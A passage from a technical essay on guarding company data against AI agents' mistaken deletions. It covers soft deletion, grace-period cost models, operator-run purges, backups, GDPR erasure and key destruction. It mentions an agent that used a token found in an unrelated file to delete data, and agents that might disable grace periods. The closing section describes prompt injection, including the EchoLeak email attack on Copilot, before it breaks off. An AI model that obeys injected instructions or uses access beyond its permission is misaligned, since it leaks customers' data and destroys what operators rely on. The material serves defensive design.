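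*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five agent frameworks resume interrupted work, using scripted steps instead of a model. LangGraph did not repeat finished steps after a pause for human input, but it repeated some after a crash. CrewAI repeated finished steps, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, the action awaiting approval ran once per process in 36 of 40 test configurations. Khan fixed this by requiring a process to claim the approval in a shared record before running any step, so only one could proceed.

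ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, would sit between the agent and its tools and keep a log of irreversible actions that no restore can erase. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log:

- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier result without acting again.
- If the purpose differs, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
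- If the call relies on a used approval, it warns the agent before the call goes out.

Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence yet, and they expect the second model to make mistakes. If a customer wants to pay the same person $500 again, the model might treat the new payment as a repeat of the first and return the old receipt. The agent would then report a payment that never happened.

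## Soft deletion with a grace period

Checkpoints and change logs can restore only what someone saved before the agent acted. Soft deletion changes the delete command so that it marks the data as deleted and hides it but leaves it in place. The booking company's agent already does this when it fills in `archived_at`, but the archived customers' rows stay in the table forever, which is a problem if the company ever has to erase them. A grace period gives employees a fixed time after the deletion to restore the customer, after which the company may destroy the row.

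### From live to purged

A record can be live, soft-deleted, due for purge or purged. A company can require a separate permission for each change of state, so it can let an agent soft-delete a customer's record without letting it make any other change.

| Move | What happens to the data | Who may cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live to soft-deleted | Normal queries stop showing it | The agent |
| Soft-deleted to due for purge | Nothing | The clock |
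| Soft-deleted or due for purge to live | Normal queries show it again | An employee |
| Due for purge to purged | The database destroys it | The holder of the `purger` credential |

A record due for purge is still intact, and an employee can restore it until the purge runs. Many services skip this state and destroy the data automatically when the grace period ends.

The company could also let the agent restore customers, so it can repair a mistake it notices. But then the agent could bring back a customer whom an employee had removed for a good reason.

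### What list, get and restore return

Google's *Soft delete*, rule AIP-164 in the company's guide to designing APIs, specifies how a service should answer requests about soft-deleted data. Its Delete request marks the record and returns it with two dates, `delete_time` and `purge_time`. The other answers depend on the record's state:

| Request | Live record | Soft-deleted record | Purged record |
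| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List | Included | Left out unless the caller asks for it | Left out |
| Get | Returned | Returned | Error: not found |
| Delete | Marked and returned | Error: not found, unless the caller allows for missing records | Error: not found |
| Undelete | Error: already exists | Restored and returned | Error: not found |
| Expunge | Destroyed | Destroyed | Error: not found |

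List and Get deliberately treat archived customers differently. An agent that calls List won't see them, but an employee who knows a customer's identifier can still use Get to look the customer up and see when the purge is due.

The dates in the reply matter because a caller may otherwise think the deletion failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, an August 2026 post on Railway's support forum, meirelon described trying to remove a leftover volume. Railway's API returned `true`, but the volume still appeared in the list. meirelon tried five approaches, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service. The deletion had worked, but the volume was in its 48-hour grace period. meirelon suggested that the reply mention the 48 hours. An agent that got the same reply might also keep trying, and it might find a command that destroys the volume immediately.

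Expunge, which Google added to AIP-164 on 28 April 2026, permanently deletes records. It works on live records as well as soft-deleted ones, so an agent with permission to use it could skip the grace period. AIP-164 requires services that offer Expunge to give it a separate permission from Delete, so an operator can grant an agent Delete and withhold Expunge.

Google's file storage service, Cloud Storage, is stricter. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, nobody can destroy a soft-deleted file before its retention period ends. The period is 7 days by default, and customers can extend it to up to 90. Cloud Storage also keeps the old version of a file when someone overwrites it, whereas `archived_at` does not preserve an overwritten phone number.

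An agent with enough permissions can still bypass the grace period. Google Cloud lets customers set the period to zero, so an agent that can change this setting could turn off the protection and then delete files permanently. Files that were already soft-deleted keep their original grace period. Soft deletion also doesn't protect files when the whole project is deleted. The agent's account should not have permission to change the grace period or delete the project.

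### Railway's 48-hour workflow

Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) introduced a delay for deleted projects in March 2025. Volumes followed in August, with Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025), which noted that deleting a volume had been final until then. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, published simplified code for the volume delay. It works like this:

1. A user deletes a volume in the dashboard and deploys the change. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor.
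2. Railway starts a workflow in Temporal, a program that keeps long jobs going even if a server crashes. The workflow writes a time 48 hours ahead into the volume's `deletedAt` field.
3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits for a cancel signal or for the 48 hours to pass.
5. If someone cancels, the workflow clears `deletedAt` and restores the volume.
6. Otherwise it starts a second workflow, which detaches the volume and has the machine that stores it run `zfs destroy -r`. This command destroys the volume and everything stored under it.

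Two details of the code show how a delay can fail. The function that starts the workflow begins with this test:

```js
if (!delayDeletion || !user || !patchId)
```

If the test is true, Railway deletes the volume immediately. A missing user or a missing `patchId` (the identifier for the set of staged changes) therefore has the same effect as a request for no delay. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. A safer function would delete nothing until it had the missing information.

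If the workflow fails, the error handler clears `deletedAt`, which cancels the deletion, and reports the failure. That is the right response during the 48-hour grace period, because at worst someone has to delete the volume again. But the handler also covers step 6. If the machine destroyed the volume and the workflow then failed while cleaning up its records, the handler would mark the volume as live even though its data was gone. Railway's full code may deal with this case.

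Railway originally built the delay only into changes made from the dashboard, so it did not apply to the API. The API's older `volumeDelete` operation deleted volumes immediately, as customers' scripts expected. A delay can break such a script. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user had deleted a service and wanted to reinstall it, but the old volume still counted towards the user's storage limit.

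Railway changed the API in the last week of April 2026, after the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that `volumeDelete` now waits 48 hours too. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups.

It is less clear whether the grace period applies when someone deletes a larger unit that contains the volume. In *Accidental Deletions of live Environment*, ebuka101 asked Railway to restore a live environment that an engineer had deleted 24 hours earlier. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was final because the grace period didn't cover environments. That was before the API change, and Abdelwahab has since written that all deletions are soft, but the changelog mentions only volumes.

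Customers also need to know how to restore their data. In July 2026, a customer who had deleted the wrong development volume noticed in time and tried to attach it to a running service. The command reported success, but the customer still couldn't access the files and lost the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), Railway's support bot explained that a soft-deleted volume is frozen and is restored through a link emailed to the administrators.

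### How long the grace period should be

A 48-hour grace period would have been long enough at PocketOS, where Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. It would probably not help the booking company's three customers, who may not call until they have a trip coming up.

*Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common grace periods. It says there is little reason to wait longer than 60 days because, in Google's experience, people report or detect most data problems and account hijackings within that time. "Most" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, and the count excludes problems that nobody ever detects.

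The chapter also reports that the most devastating sudden deletions at Google came from developers changing deletion code in a system they didn't know well, especially code that processes data in large batches. A coding agent is often in the same position. For developers who use a cloud service, the chapter recommends an extra layer called lazy deletion, in which the storage provider keeps the data for up to a few weeks after the application can no longer reach it. No credential the application holds can shorten this period.

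An operator can work out a suitable length by adding up two costs. A longer grace period means more storage, and a shorter one means that more mistakes come to light too late. If the grace period is *T* days, the average cost per day is

C(T) = s·v·T + λL(1 − F(T))

Here *s* is the price of storing a gigabyte for a day and *v* is the number of gigabytes deleted each day. The system always holds the last *T* days of deletions, which is *v*·*T* gigabytes. λ is the number of serious wrong deletions per day, *L* is the loss if nobody can restore the data, and *F*(*T*) is the share of mistakes that someone finds within *T* days.

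Suppose that the time to find a mistake follows an exponential distribution with a mean of μ days. This means that an undiscovered mistake is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however old it is. The share still undiscovered after *T* days is then e^(−T/μ). The cost is lowest where one more day of storage costs exactly as much as it saves:

s·v = (λL/μ) × e^(−T/μ)

Solving for *T* gives

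T* = μ ln(λL / (s·v·μ))

The following numbers are illustrative assumptions. Mistakes take 5 days to find on average (μ = 5). Unrecovered mistakes would cost $200 a day (λL = 200), for example one loss of $20,000 every 100 days. Each extra day of grace period adds $0.05 to the daily storage bill (s·v = 0.05). Then λL / (s·v·μ) is 200/0.25, or 800, and T* is 5 × ln 800, or about 33 days.

| Grace period | Mistakes found too late | Storage per day | Expected loss per day | Total per day |
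| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 67% | $0.10 | $134.06 | $134.16 |
| 7 days | 25% | $0.35 | $49.32 | $49.67 |
| 33 days | 0.1% | $1.65 | $0.27 | $1.92 |
| 60 days | Almost none | $3.00 | $0.00 | $3.00 |

With these numbers, a grace period that is much too short costs far more than one that is much too long. T* also doesn't depend heavily on the size of the loss, the hardest number to estimate. If λL were only $20 a day, T* would still be 22 days.

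The best length for a grace period depends much more on how long people take to find the slowest mistakes. Suppose nine mistakes in ten still take 5 days to find on average, but the tenth takes 100. With a grace period of 33 days, 7% of mistakes would be found too late, and the total cost would be about $16 a day. The best length would be about 139 days, at $12 a day. At 60 days the total would be $14, so the chapter's advice would still be reasonable even if many mistakes were found slowly.

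The grace period must also leave enough time to restore the data. Google Cloud estimates that Cloud Storage restores about 10 million files an hour, so a billion files take around four days. If a restore takes *r* days, the best length becomes T* + *r*, or about 37 days in the first example.

The storage term is easier to fill in with real figures. *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) describes a customer who deletes 100,000 gigabytes a month at a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Keeping the deleted files for 7 days adds (7/30.4375) × 100,000 × $0.02, or $459.96, to the monthly bill, a 2.3% increase if the customer stores a million gigabytes in all. At the same price, the $0.05 in the example corresponds to about 76 gigabytes of deletions a day.

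A grace period can make temporary files far more expensive to store. With a 7-day grace period, a file deleted after an hour takes up storage for another 168 hours, so the customer pays 169 times as much for it. An agent that creates and deletes test files all day could run up a large bill. Google Cloud advises customers to put temporary files in separate storage with soft deletion switched off. The agent's deletions there are final, so the operator has to make sure nothing valuable ends up in that storage.

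### Leach's case against soft deletion

Storage is hardly an issue for the booking company, since 40 archived rows take up about 20 kilobytes. But in *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, the programmer Brandur Leach argues that a `deleted_at` column in every table causes more trouble than it prevents.

One objection is that every query now has to exclude the deleted rows, including queries an agent writes itself, and sooner or later one won't. Suppose the company repeats its duplicate search next year and the agent leaves out `archived_at IS NULL`. It would find the 40 archived customers, pair each with its live duplicate and might archive the live row this time, leaving both archived.

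The database itself can filter out deleted rows. *What Are Soft Deletes, and How Are They Implemented?* describes replacing the table with a view, a stored query that looks like a table to other programs but omits those rows. Dashbit's *Soft deletes with Ecto and PostgreSQL* also uses views, along with rules that PostgreSQL applies to commands.

Microsoft's *Enable Soft Delete in Azure SQL* (2026) recommends a stricter method for databases that agents reach through MCP. A security policy hides deleted rows from the agent's account, whatever query the agent writes. The agent can't restore a row either, because an UPDATE can't find it. Microsoft's sample code has two weaknesses. It lets the account update every column, so an agent could still overwrite the data or mark all the rows as deleted with one command. It also records deletion as a yes or no without a date, so an administrator couldn't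 tell rows the agent had just deleted from rows someone deleted last year, or when a grace period should end.

Leach also objects that soft deletion bypasses the checks between tables. A database can block the deletion of a customer who still has invoices, but setting `deleted_at` doesn't trigger that check because the row is still there. The customer disappears from view and the invoices remain. The booking company needs its `merges` table for this reason.

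Soft-deleted rows also pile up. In *The challenges of soft delete*, Alex B describes a system in which an automated tool deleted and recreated the same records on every run, leaving millions of dead rows. Purging them can be difficult because the checks between tables apply again, so the purge must also remove everything that depends on each row. Leach's purge command covers 30 tables. If a developer adds another table and forgets to update the command, the purge may start failing a year later, when the first affected rows are due to be purged.

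Leach's last objection is that hardly anyone restores anything. Leach knew of no case in more than ten years at Heroku, Stripe and a later employer, although a former colleague afterwards said that Stripe had occasionally restored customer records. When an important customer of Heroku, which hosts applications, accidentally deleted an application, the staff decided not to restore it because the deletion had also changed other systems. Nobody had ever tried to reverse all those changes, and the staff did not want to try for the first time in an emergency. They built a new application and copied the data across instead.

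Other companies restore data regularly. Google's chapter says its most popular office products need soft deletion because the support work would otherwise be unmanageable. The difference may be that Google gives its support staff a tool for restoring data, while Heroku had only the column. Leach's experience also comes from companies where people and tested programs deleted the data. Nobody has published how often companies restore data that agents have deleted. The Heroku case is still a good reason to practise restoring data before an agent deletes something that's needed.

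### A separate table for deleted records

As a compromise, Leach suggests moving deleted rows to a table of their own. In the booking company's database, the command could look like this:

```sql
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 2210 RETURNING *
)
INSERT INTO deleted_records (table_name, record_id, data)
SELECT 'customers', id, to_jsonb(gone) FROM gone;
```

It deletes the father's row and saves a copy as JSON, a text format that can hold a row from any table. Queries on the customer table no longer need a condition to exclude deleted rows, the checks between tables work again, and a short command can purge everything older than a chosen date. Restoring a row is harder because someone has to turn the JSON back into columns. Leach accepts this because restores are rare.

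The command also contains a real DELETE, so the agent's account needs the permission that `agent_edit` was designed to do without. An agent with that permission could delete rows without saving a copy. Alex B's version prevents this with a trigger that copies every row before the database deletes it. As with a change log, the agent must be unable to switch off the trigger or change the table of copies.

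Alex B's trigger also records why each row was deleted. If the database deletes a customer's bookings along with the customer, each copied booking lists the customer as the cause, so an employee can find and restore them together. But the published code records only the first row deleted in a transaction as the cause. If the agent deleted 40 customers with one command, the copies of all 40 customers and their bookings would list the first customer as the cause. An employee looking for the father's bookings would have to search the copied rows for his customer number instead.

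### Deletions that spread to linked data

Facebook has the same problem on a much larger scale, because a deleted account can have photos, comments and messages in several databases. Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues (2020), in *DELF*, describe the system that carries out the company's deletions. Developers have to label every link between two types of data before they can use it:

| Label | Effect on the linked data | Example from the booking company |
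| --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | It stays, and only the link disappears | Deleting a booking leaves the flight |
| Deep | DELF deletes it too | Deleting a customer deletes the bookings |
| Refcount | DELF deletes it when the last link to it disappears | A shared itinerary goes with its last traveller |

When a user deletes an account, DELF works through these steps:

1. It deletes the account record at once. The photos still exist for now, but the website checks that a photo's owner exists before showing it, so they disappear from view as well.
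2. In the background, DELF follows the links and deletes the data according to the labels. It writes a copy of each item to a restoration log.
3. The copies last 90 days. DELF encrypts them and keeps the keys for only that long.
4. To undo a deletion, DELF reads the log backwards. It restores the photos before the account that links to them, so that no restored record points to something missing.

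DELF stops a restore early if it can't succeed, for example because another user has since registered the deleted account's phone number. The booking company could run into the same conflict if it restored a customer whose email address now belonged to a newer account.

An expert at Facebook checked the 334 labels that developers had added over four days and found 8 errors. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues estimate that developers mislabel about two types of link a day. DELF looks for such errors by comparing labels with real data. For instance, if a photo is always created at the same moment as the link to it, the two probably belong together and the label should be deep.

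Facebook used the restoration logs in 21 incidents between February and December 2019. The paper describes two of them in detail, along with an older loss that engineers had to repair from ordinary backups and one that came to light too late:

| What Facebook deleted by mistake | Time until discovery | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 100 million device records | Same day | 12 hours, with 2 engineers |
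| About 17,000 Instagram photos | Within 10 days | About 10 days, with 2 engineers |
| Hundreds of millions of videos | 100 days | 70 days, using backups, with over 10 teams; some videos lost |
| Videos that an application wrongly asked to delete | 2 years | Significant permanent loss |

The loss of the device records is the closest match to an agent's mistake. A developer wrote a job to clean up invalid records, but an error made it delete a whole batch whenever one record in it was invalid. The photos disappeared because developers had reused a deep link for a new sharing feature, so anyone who shared a photo and then deleted the discussion about it also deleted the original.

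Recovery was much quicker with the logs, but the cases also differ in size, so the logs may not be the only reason. The discovery times are a clearer guide to choosing a grace period. A grace period of 48 hours would have covered only the device records. Sixty or ninety days would also have covered the photos, but not the videos.

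## Final purge by a human operator

When a grace period ends, the booking company could delete archived customer records automatically, as Facebook does with its saved copies, or keep them until an employee purges them.

The main argument for having an employee run the purge is that it is the only step where a mistake can't be undone. The purge is also rarely urgent. A permission prompt holds up the agent's work, which gives the user a reason to dismiss it. But a customer record awaiting the purge is already hidden from normal use, so an operator can spend an hour reviewing a month of deletions without delaying anyone.

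The operator adds no protection if the agent can log in as the operator, or if the operator asks an agent to run the purge. The agent at PocketOS found its token in a file unrelated to its job, so no computer that runs an agent should hold the password for `purger`, including the operator's own laptop if they use a coding agent there. The operator could log in from a separate computer with a hardware key, a small device that they must touch at each login.

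### From the mark to the purge

At the booking company, with a grace period of 60 days, the procedure could look like this:

1. The agent archives a customer. A trigger sets `archived_at` to the current time, and the change log records the task.
2. For 60 days, an employee can restore the customer.
3. Every Monday, a program that the agent can't change lists the customers whose grace period has ended.
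4. The operator reviews this queue, strikes out anything doubtful and approves the rest. The approval stores each customer's identifier and archiving date in a table that the agent can't write to.
5. The operator logs in as `purger` and destroys the approved rows, along with their old values in the change log.
6. A purge log records who purged which identifiers, when, and under which approval. It holds no names or phone numbers, since it would otherwise preserve what the purge was meant to destroy.

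The trigger in step 1 is needed because `agent_edit` can write any date into `archived_at`. If the model entered the date of a customer's last trip instead of today's date, the customer's record could be due for purge immediately.

The command in step 5 might be:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers c
USING approved_purges a
WHERE c.id = a.customer_id
  AND c.archived_at = a.archived_at
  AND c.archived_at < now() - interval '60 days';
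```

The condition on the archiving date skips any customer whom a colleague has restored since the review. PostgreSQL reports how many rows it deleted. If the number matches the approved list, the operator types COMMIT to make the deletion final, and otherwise ROLLBACK to undo it. The company should also use PostgreSQL's row restrictions to limit `purger` to customers whose grace period has ended, so that a mistyped command can't delete a live customer.

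The agent did not have permission to move bookings, so any bookings made under a duplicate row are still attached to it, even in the 37 correct merges. If the database deletes a customer's bookings along with the customer's row, the purge will destroy part of those people's travel history. The company should instead set the database to refuse to delete a row that still has bookings. Before the purge, an employee should move the bookings to the row that stays and log where each one came from.

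### What the operator has to see

Suppose none of the three wrongly archived customers has called by 30 January 2027, when the grace period for the 40 ends. Customer numbers alone wouldn't reveal them, so the queue might look like this, with invented figures:

| What the queue shows | For this job | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of customers, beside the usual number | 40, usually at most 6 a week | A runaway job |
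| The task and who requested it | "Remove duplicate customers", from a manager | A deletion nobody requested |
| Each customer beside the one that stays | 40 pairs | Two people treated as one |
| Linked records | 55 bookings, 2 of them for future trips | Customers who are still active |
| Events since archiving | 1 failed login | Someone looking for a lost account |

A program should compute these figures from the database and the change log, because the agent would repeat its mistake in its own summary and describe all 40 as duplicates.

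For the first row of the table, Google suggests an alert when deletions across all users exceed an extreme threshold, such as ten times the 95th percentile of the usual rate. Total deletions are steadier than individual users' deletions, which vary so much that engineers often resist such alerts. If the booking company's 95th percentile is 6 customers a week, the threshold is 60. The alert would catch an agent that archived all 10,000 customers, but not this job. The alert should also run when the agent marks the data, so that staff have the whole grace period to react.

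Reading a random sample is a weak check on so few errors. If the operator reads *n* of the 40 pairs, the chance of missing all three wrong ones is

(40 − n)(39 − n)(38 − n) / (40 × 39 × 38)

An operator who checks 5 randomly chosen pairs has a 34% chance of seeing at least one wrong pair. Checking 10 raises the chance to 59%, and checking 20 raises it to 88%. Forty pairs are few enough to read in full. In a batch of thousands, the operator could start with suspicious pairs, such as those involving customers with future trips, and then check a random sample of the rest.

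None of these signs is conclusive, because a true duplicate can have a future booking and a wrongly archived customer may have done nothing for a year. The company could also write to the customers a week or two before the purge. The father and son share an email address, but either would know that they are two people.

### Unread queues and full disks

An operator who approves every batch without reading it provides no more protection than a timer. The closest evidence on how carefully operators would read comes from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, in which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two operators each caught 13.6% of bad batches independently, together they would catch about 25%. In practice, the second operator may rely on the first, which would reduce the gain.

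A weekly batch should at least be easier to read than a stream of prompts. The company could also test its operators by occasionally adding a live customer's record to the queue and blocking the purge from deleting it. If an operator approves the deletion, the company knows the review isn't working.

The operator may instead never process the queue. The data then stays, which is safe but adds to the storage bill. If the queue always ran a week late, the Cloud Storage customer in Noer and Roth's example would pay about another $460 a month. A full disk can also stop live services, and somebody may then approve a large purge in a hurry. The company needs a deputy for the operator and an alert well before the disk fills up.

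### Letting data expire automatically

| Situation | Purge by an operator | Automatic expiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody looks at the queue | Data stays | Data goes on schedule |
| The agent marked the wrong data | The operator may notice | Data goes unless someone noticed earlier |
| A legal deadline approaches | The operator may miss it | The system meets it if it works |
| Billions of records | Nobody can review them | Practical |

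An automatic purge can also destroy data that nobody marked for deletion. In February 2012, Google Music, a service that stored people's songs, began using a new version of the program that purged tracks users had deleted. A month later, a user reported that some songs were being skipped. Google's engineers found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks, affecting 21,000 users. Its stages depended on timing assumptions that had become less reliable as the service grew.

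Trucks brought more than 5,000 backup tapes to a data centre, and Google restored 436,223 tracks in just under seven days. The other 161,000 or so had disappeared before Google backed them up. Most were shop-bought or promotional songs that Google could supply again, and it had users' devices upload the rest again. An operator might not have caught this error either, because the program's job was to delete very large numbers of tracks. Google later improved its monitoring for runaway deletions.

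### Netflix's deletion platform

Netflix relies on automatic checks and a 30-day recovery period instead of an operator. Arvind and Liu, in *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix*, describe how the company deletes the data of former customers and of test accounts, which its engineers create to try out the live service:

1. An audit job compares backup copies of two tables. One lists the relevant account identifiers, and the other holds the data. Working from backups keeps the load off the live database.
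2. A validation job checks the results again, because the backups may be hours old and someone may have restored an account since.
3. A delete service removes the data, and slows down when the database is busy.
4. A journal receives a full copy of each deleted record and keeps it for 30 days.
5. The next audit looks for data that the service failed to delete or that has come back.

Deleted data can come back because Netflix keeps several copies of its databases. If one machine is down for too long, it misses the deletion, and its old copy can spread to the other machines when it restarts. This happened at Netflix the month before the talk.

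Arvind explained that problems usually show up within a week, so 30 days leaves a margin. When Netflix restores a record, it sets the timestamp one millisecond after the original, so the restored copy doesn't replace anything written later. Netflix writes to the journal asynchronously to avoid slowing deletions, so a deletion could succeed while the journal's copy of the record is lost, unless the platform guards against this in another way.

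Arvind and Liu had identified 76.8 billion rows that could be deleted. At one row a second, a person would need about 2,400 years to review them all. InfoQ's *Netflix Tackles Data Deletion at Scale with Centralized Platform Architecture* gives 76.8 billion as the number of rows deleted and reports that the platform has had no data loss incidents. But much of this data had been unused, so if the platform deleted the wrong record, its owner might take more than a week to notice.

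People still decide what the platform deletes, because the owners of each dataset declare what it holds and which field identifies the customer. An agent that could add identifiers to the deletion list could destroy data without delete permission, so the list needs the same protection as the `purger` credential.

A smaller company can combine the two approaches. It could let data that its own tested programs routinely delete expire automatically, and hold anything an agent marked for deletion, or any deletion larger than the usual volume, for an operator.

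### Locks in cloud storage

Cloud providers offer locks that restrict even an administrator:

| Lock | Example | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retention lock | Object Lock in Amazon's S3 file storage | Blocks deletion of a stored version before a set date |
| Purge protection | Microsoft's Azure Key Vault | Blocks the purge of a deleted key before its grace period ends |
| Second factor | MFA Delete in Amazon S3 | Requires a code from a separate device to destroy a stored version |
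| Approval by two people | Multi-user authorization in Azure Backup | Requires a second administrator's permission for steps such as switching off soft deletion |

Amazon's retention lock has two modes. In governance mode, an account with a special permission can delete a locked file before its retention period ends, so an agent with that permission can too. In compliance mode, not even the account's owner can delete the file early, except by closing the whole account.

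A retention lock sets the earliest date for a purge, and an operator can decide what happens after that date. With purge protection, Azure Key Vault automatically destroys a deleted key at the end of the grace period unless someone has restored it. A second factor requires a person to take part in the deletion, but it protects against an agent only if the code comes from a separate device. If a program on the same computer generates the codes, an agent with a shell may be able to read the secret used to generate them.

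A strict lock also preserves mistakes. If an agent stuck in a loop writes ten terabytes of junk into locked storage, the company pays to store it until the lock expires. A passport scan stored there by accident can't be deleted before then either.

### Backups in a separate account

A lock within an account doesn't help if the account disappears, so the company also needs copies outside it. Many companies rely on replication, which keeps synchronised copies of a database, often in different cities, but Google warns that "replication and redundancy are not recoverability". If an agent deletes a customer's record, the system deletes it from every copy, probably before anyone can stop it.

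Regularly exporting the database to a file protects against such a deletion, as long as the agent can't also delete the file. It doesn't protect against a fault in the disk system if the file is on the same disks. Google therefore advises using different kinds of storage for different copies.

The booking company's backup system should fetch the data from the live database with a read-only login. That way, the live system doesn't store any backup credentials that an agent could find. The operator who holds `purger` shouldn't be able to delete backups either, because anyone who stole that operator's login could then destroy both the data and its copies.

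Duplicates can give little protection against deletion, as UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, found in 2024. In a joint statement with Google Cloud, UniSuper (2024) said that it had kept duplicates of its systems in two geographic areas, and that the deletion of its private cloud subscription removed both. Members could not log in from 29 April until 15 May, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

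Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains the cause. In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper and left one field blank. The tool defaulted to a one-year term, and Google's system deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent notices only for deletions that a customer had requested. As in Railway's code for delayed deletion, a missing value led to the destructive outcome.

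Accounts differ about which backups saved the data. UniSuper credited backups with another provider, and The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that the fund would otherwise have lost everything. Google Cloud later wrote that backups in its own Cloud Storage, in the same region, also survived and helped with the recovery, along with another company's backup software. UniSuper's website now refers readers to Google Cloud's account for clarification. The deletion didn't affect these backups, but it's unclear whether UniSuper needed backups outside Google to recover.

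A backup with a second provider can also stay available when the first provider is down. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) report in *Incident Report* that the outage lasted about eight hours, even though Railway had spread its databases over several zones. InfoQ (2026) reports that Railway's customers couldn't reach their database backups during the outage because both the dashboard and the API were down. The backups still existed, but a customer whose agent had deleted a database that evening would have had to wait to restore it.

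A backup may also be empty or unreadable, so Google recommends automatic, continuous tests that restore the data from start to finish. When Gmail lost a significant amount of users' data in February 2011, Google's staff had already practised restoring it from tape many times, so they could estimate how long the recovery would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data within that time.

### The right to erasure

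Grace periods and backups keep data that a customer may have a legal right to have erased. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn the consent on which its use depended. Exceptions include data that the organisation needs for a legal claim or that another law requires it to keep. If tax law requires the booking company to keep Ana Ruiz's invoices, the company would probably still have to erase her phone number.

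The organisation must answer a request within one month, according to Recital 59 of the regulation, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. *Right to erasure*, guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, says that under the UK's version of the law the answer must tell the person whether the organisation has erased the data, and that the organisation can take two more months if the request is complex.

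If Ana Ruiz asks for erasure on 7 December, the company has to answer by 7 January. A 60-day grace period would run until 5 February, so erasure requests need a separate queue with a shorter grace period. If the agent marks her row on 8 December and the grace period is 14 days, the operator has from 22 December until 7 January to check and purge it. The short delay is useful because without it, a request from the son could erase the father. But a month is the maximum time for an answer, and a company that always waits that long without a reason may still be guilty of undue delay.

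Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The fines listed in the report are far smaller. The Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring requests, and a Finnish parking firm had to pay €70,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed.

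When data reaches the end of its retention period at one organisation, a tool moves it to a separate system that employees can't access, and erases it a month later. The board describes this as an interesting solution. It is close to soft deletion with a 30-day grace period. The board also found that many organisations handle erasure requests by hand, which allows human oversight but takes more work.

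Regulators don't fully agree on whether organisations must delete data from backups. The board accepts that changing a backup may be unwise, but expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and reapply them after restoring a backup. It acknowledges that it needs to clarify what "without undue delay" means for backups. The ICO allows data to stay in a backup until the backup is overwritten on schedule, provided nobody uses the data in the meantime. According to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, Poland's regulator is stricter and requires organisations to delete the data from backups too.

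The booking company should therefore keep a list of the identifiers it has erased and check the database against it after every restore. It has to store the list apart from the backups, since restoring a backup would otherwise replace the list with an old version. The deadlines may also change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but it is not yet law.

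### Destroying the key

A backup under a one-year retention lock can't be edited when a customer asks for their data to be erased. The company can still meet the request if it encrypts each customer's details with a different key and keeps the keys in a separate store. The operator destroys that customer's key, which immediately makes every encrypted copy of their details unreadable, including those in locked backups.

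According to Google Cloud (2018), a recovery period of up to 30 days could follow a customer's deletion request. Removing the data from live systems generally took about two months from the request, and removing it from backups took up to 180 days. Destroying the key could save time because nobody could then read the data still in the backups.

Destroying a key erases only the encrypted copies of a customer's data. If an agent has decrypted customers' details and saved them in a working file, that file remains readable. The keys also need backups, because accidentally losing a key would make the customer's data unrecoverable. But the data can still be decrypted while a backup of its key exists, so the company should keep those backups for only a week or two.

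Above all, only the operator should have permission to destroy encryption keys, because destroying a key purges the data it encrypts. The keys also need their own grace period and purge protection. At 32 bytes each, the keys for all 10,000 customers would fit in a 320-kilobyte file. An agent that could delete that file and its backups could make every customer's details unreadable, including the copies at another provider.

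## Harm that read-only access and undo do not prevent

The booking company can restore an archived row or destroy an encryption key, but neither affects a copy of the data that has already left the company. An agent can leak data without changing it. The role `agent_read` can't alter any rows, but it can read the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 10,000 customers.

How risky this is depends on what else the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Untrusted content is anything an attacker could have written, such as a web page or an incoming email. A language model receives the user's request and the untrusted content as one run of text and can't reliably tell which instructions came from the user, so it may follow the attacker's.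 This is called prompt injection, a term Willison coined. If the booking company's agent has all three, a stranger can email it to ask for the customer list, and the agent may send it.

The text can also come from a legitimate company. Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data as a measure against abuse, and said in December 2026 that it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

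### An email that nobody had to open

A well-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a user's work emails, chats and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an outsider could have used it:

1. The outsider sends the user an email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The user later asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with private material.
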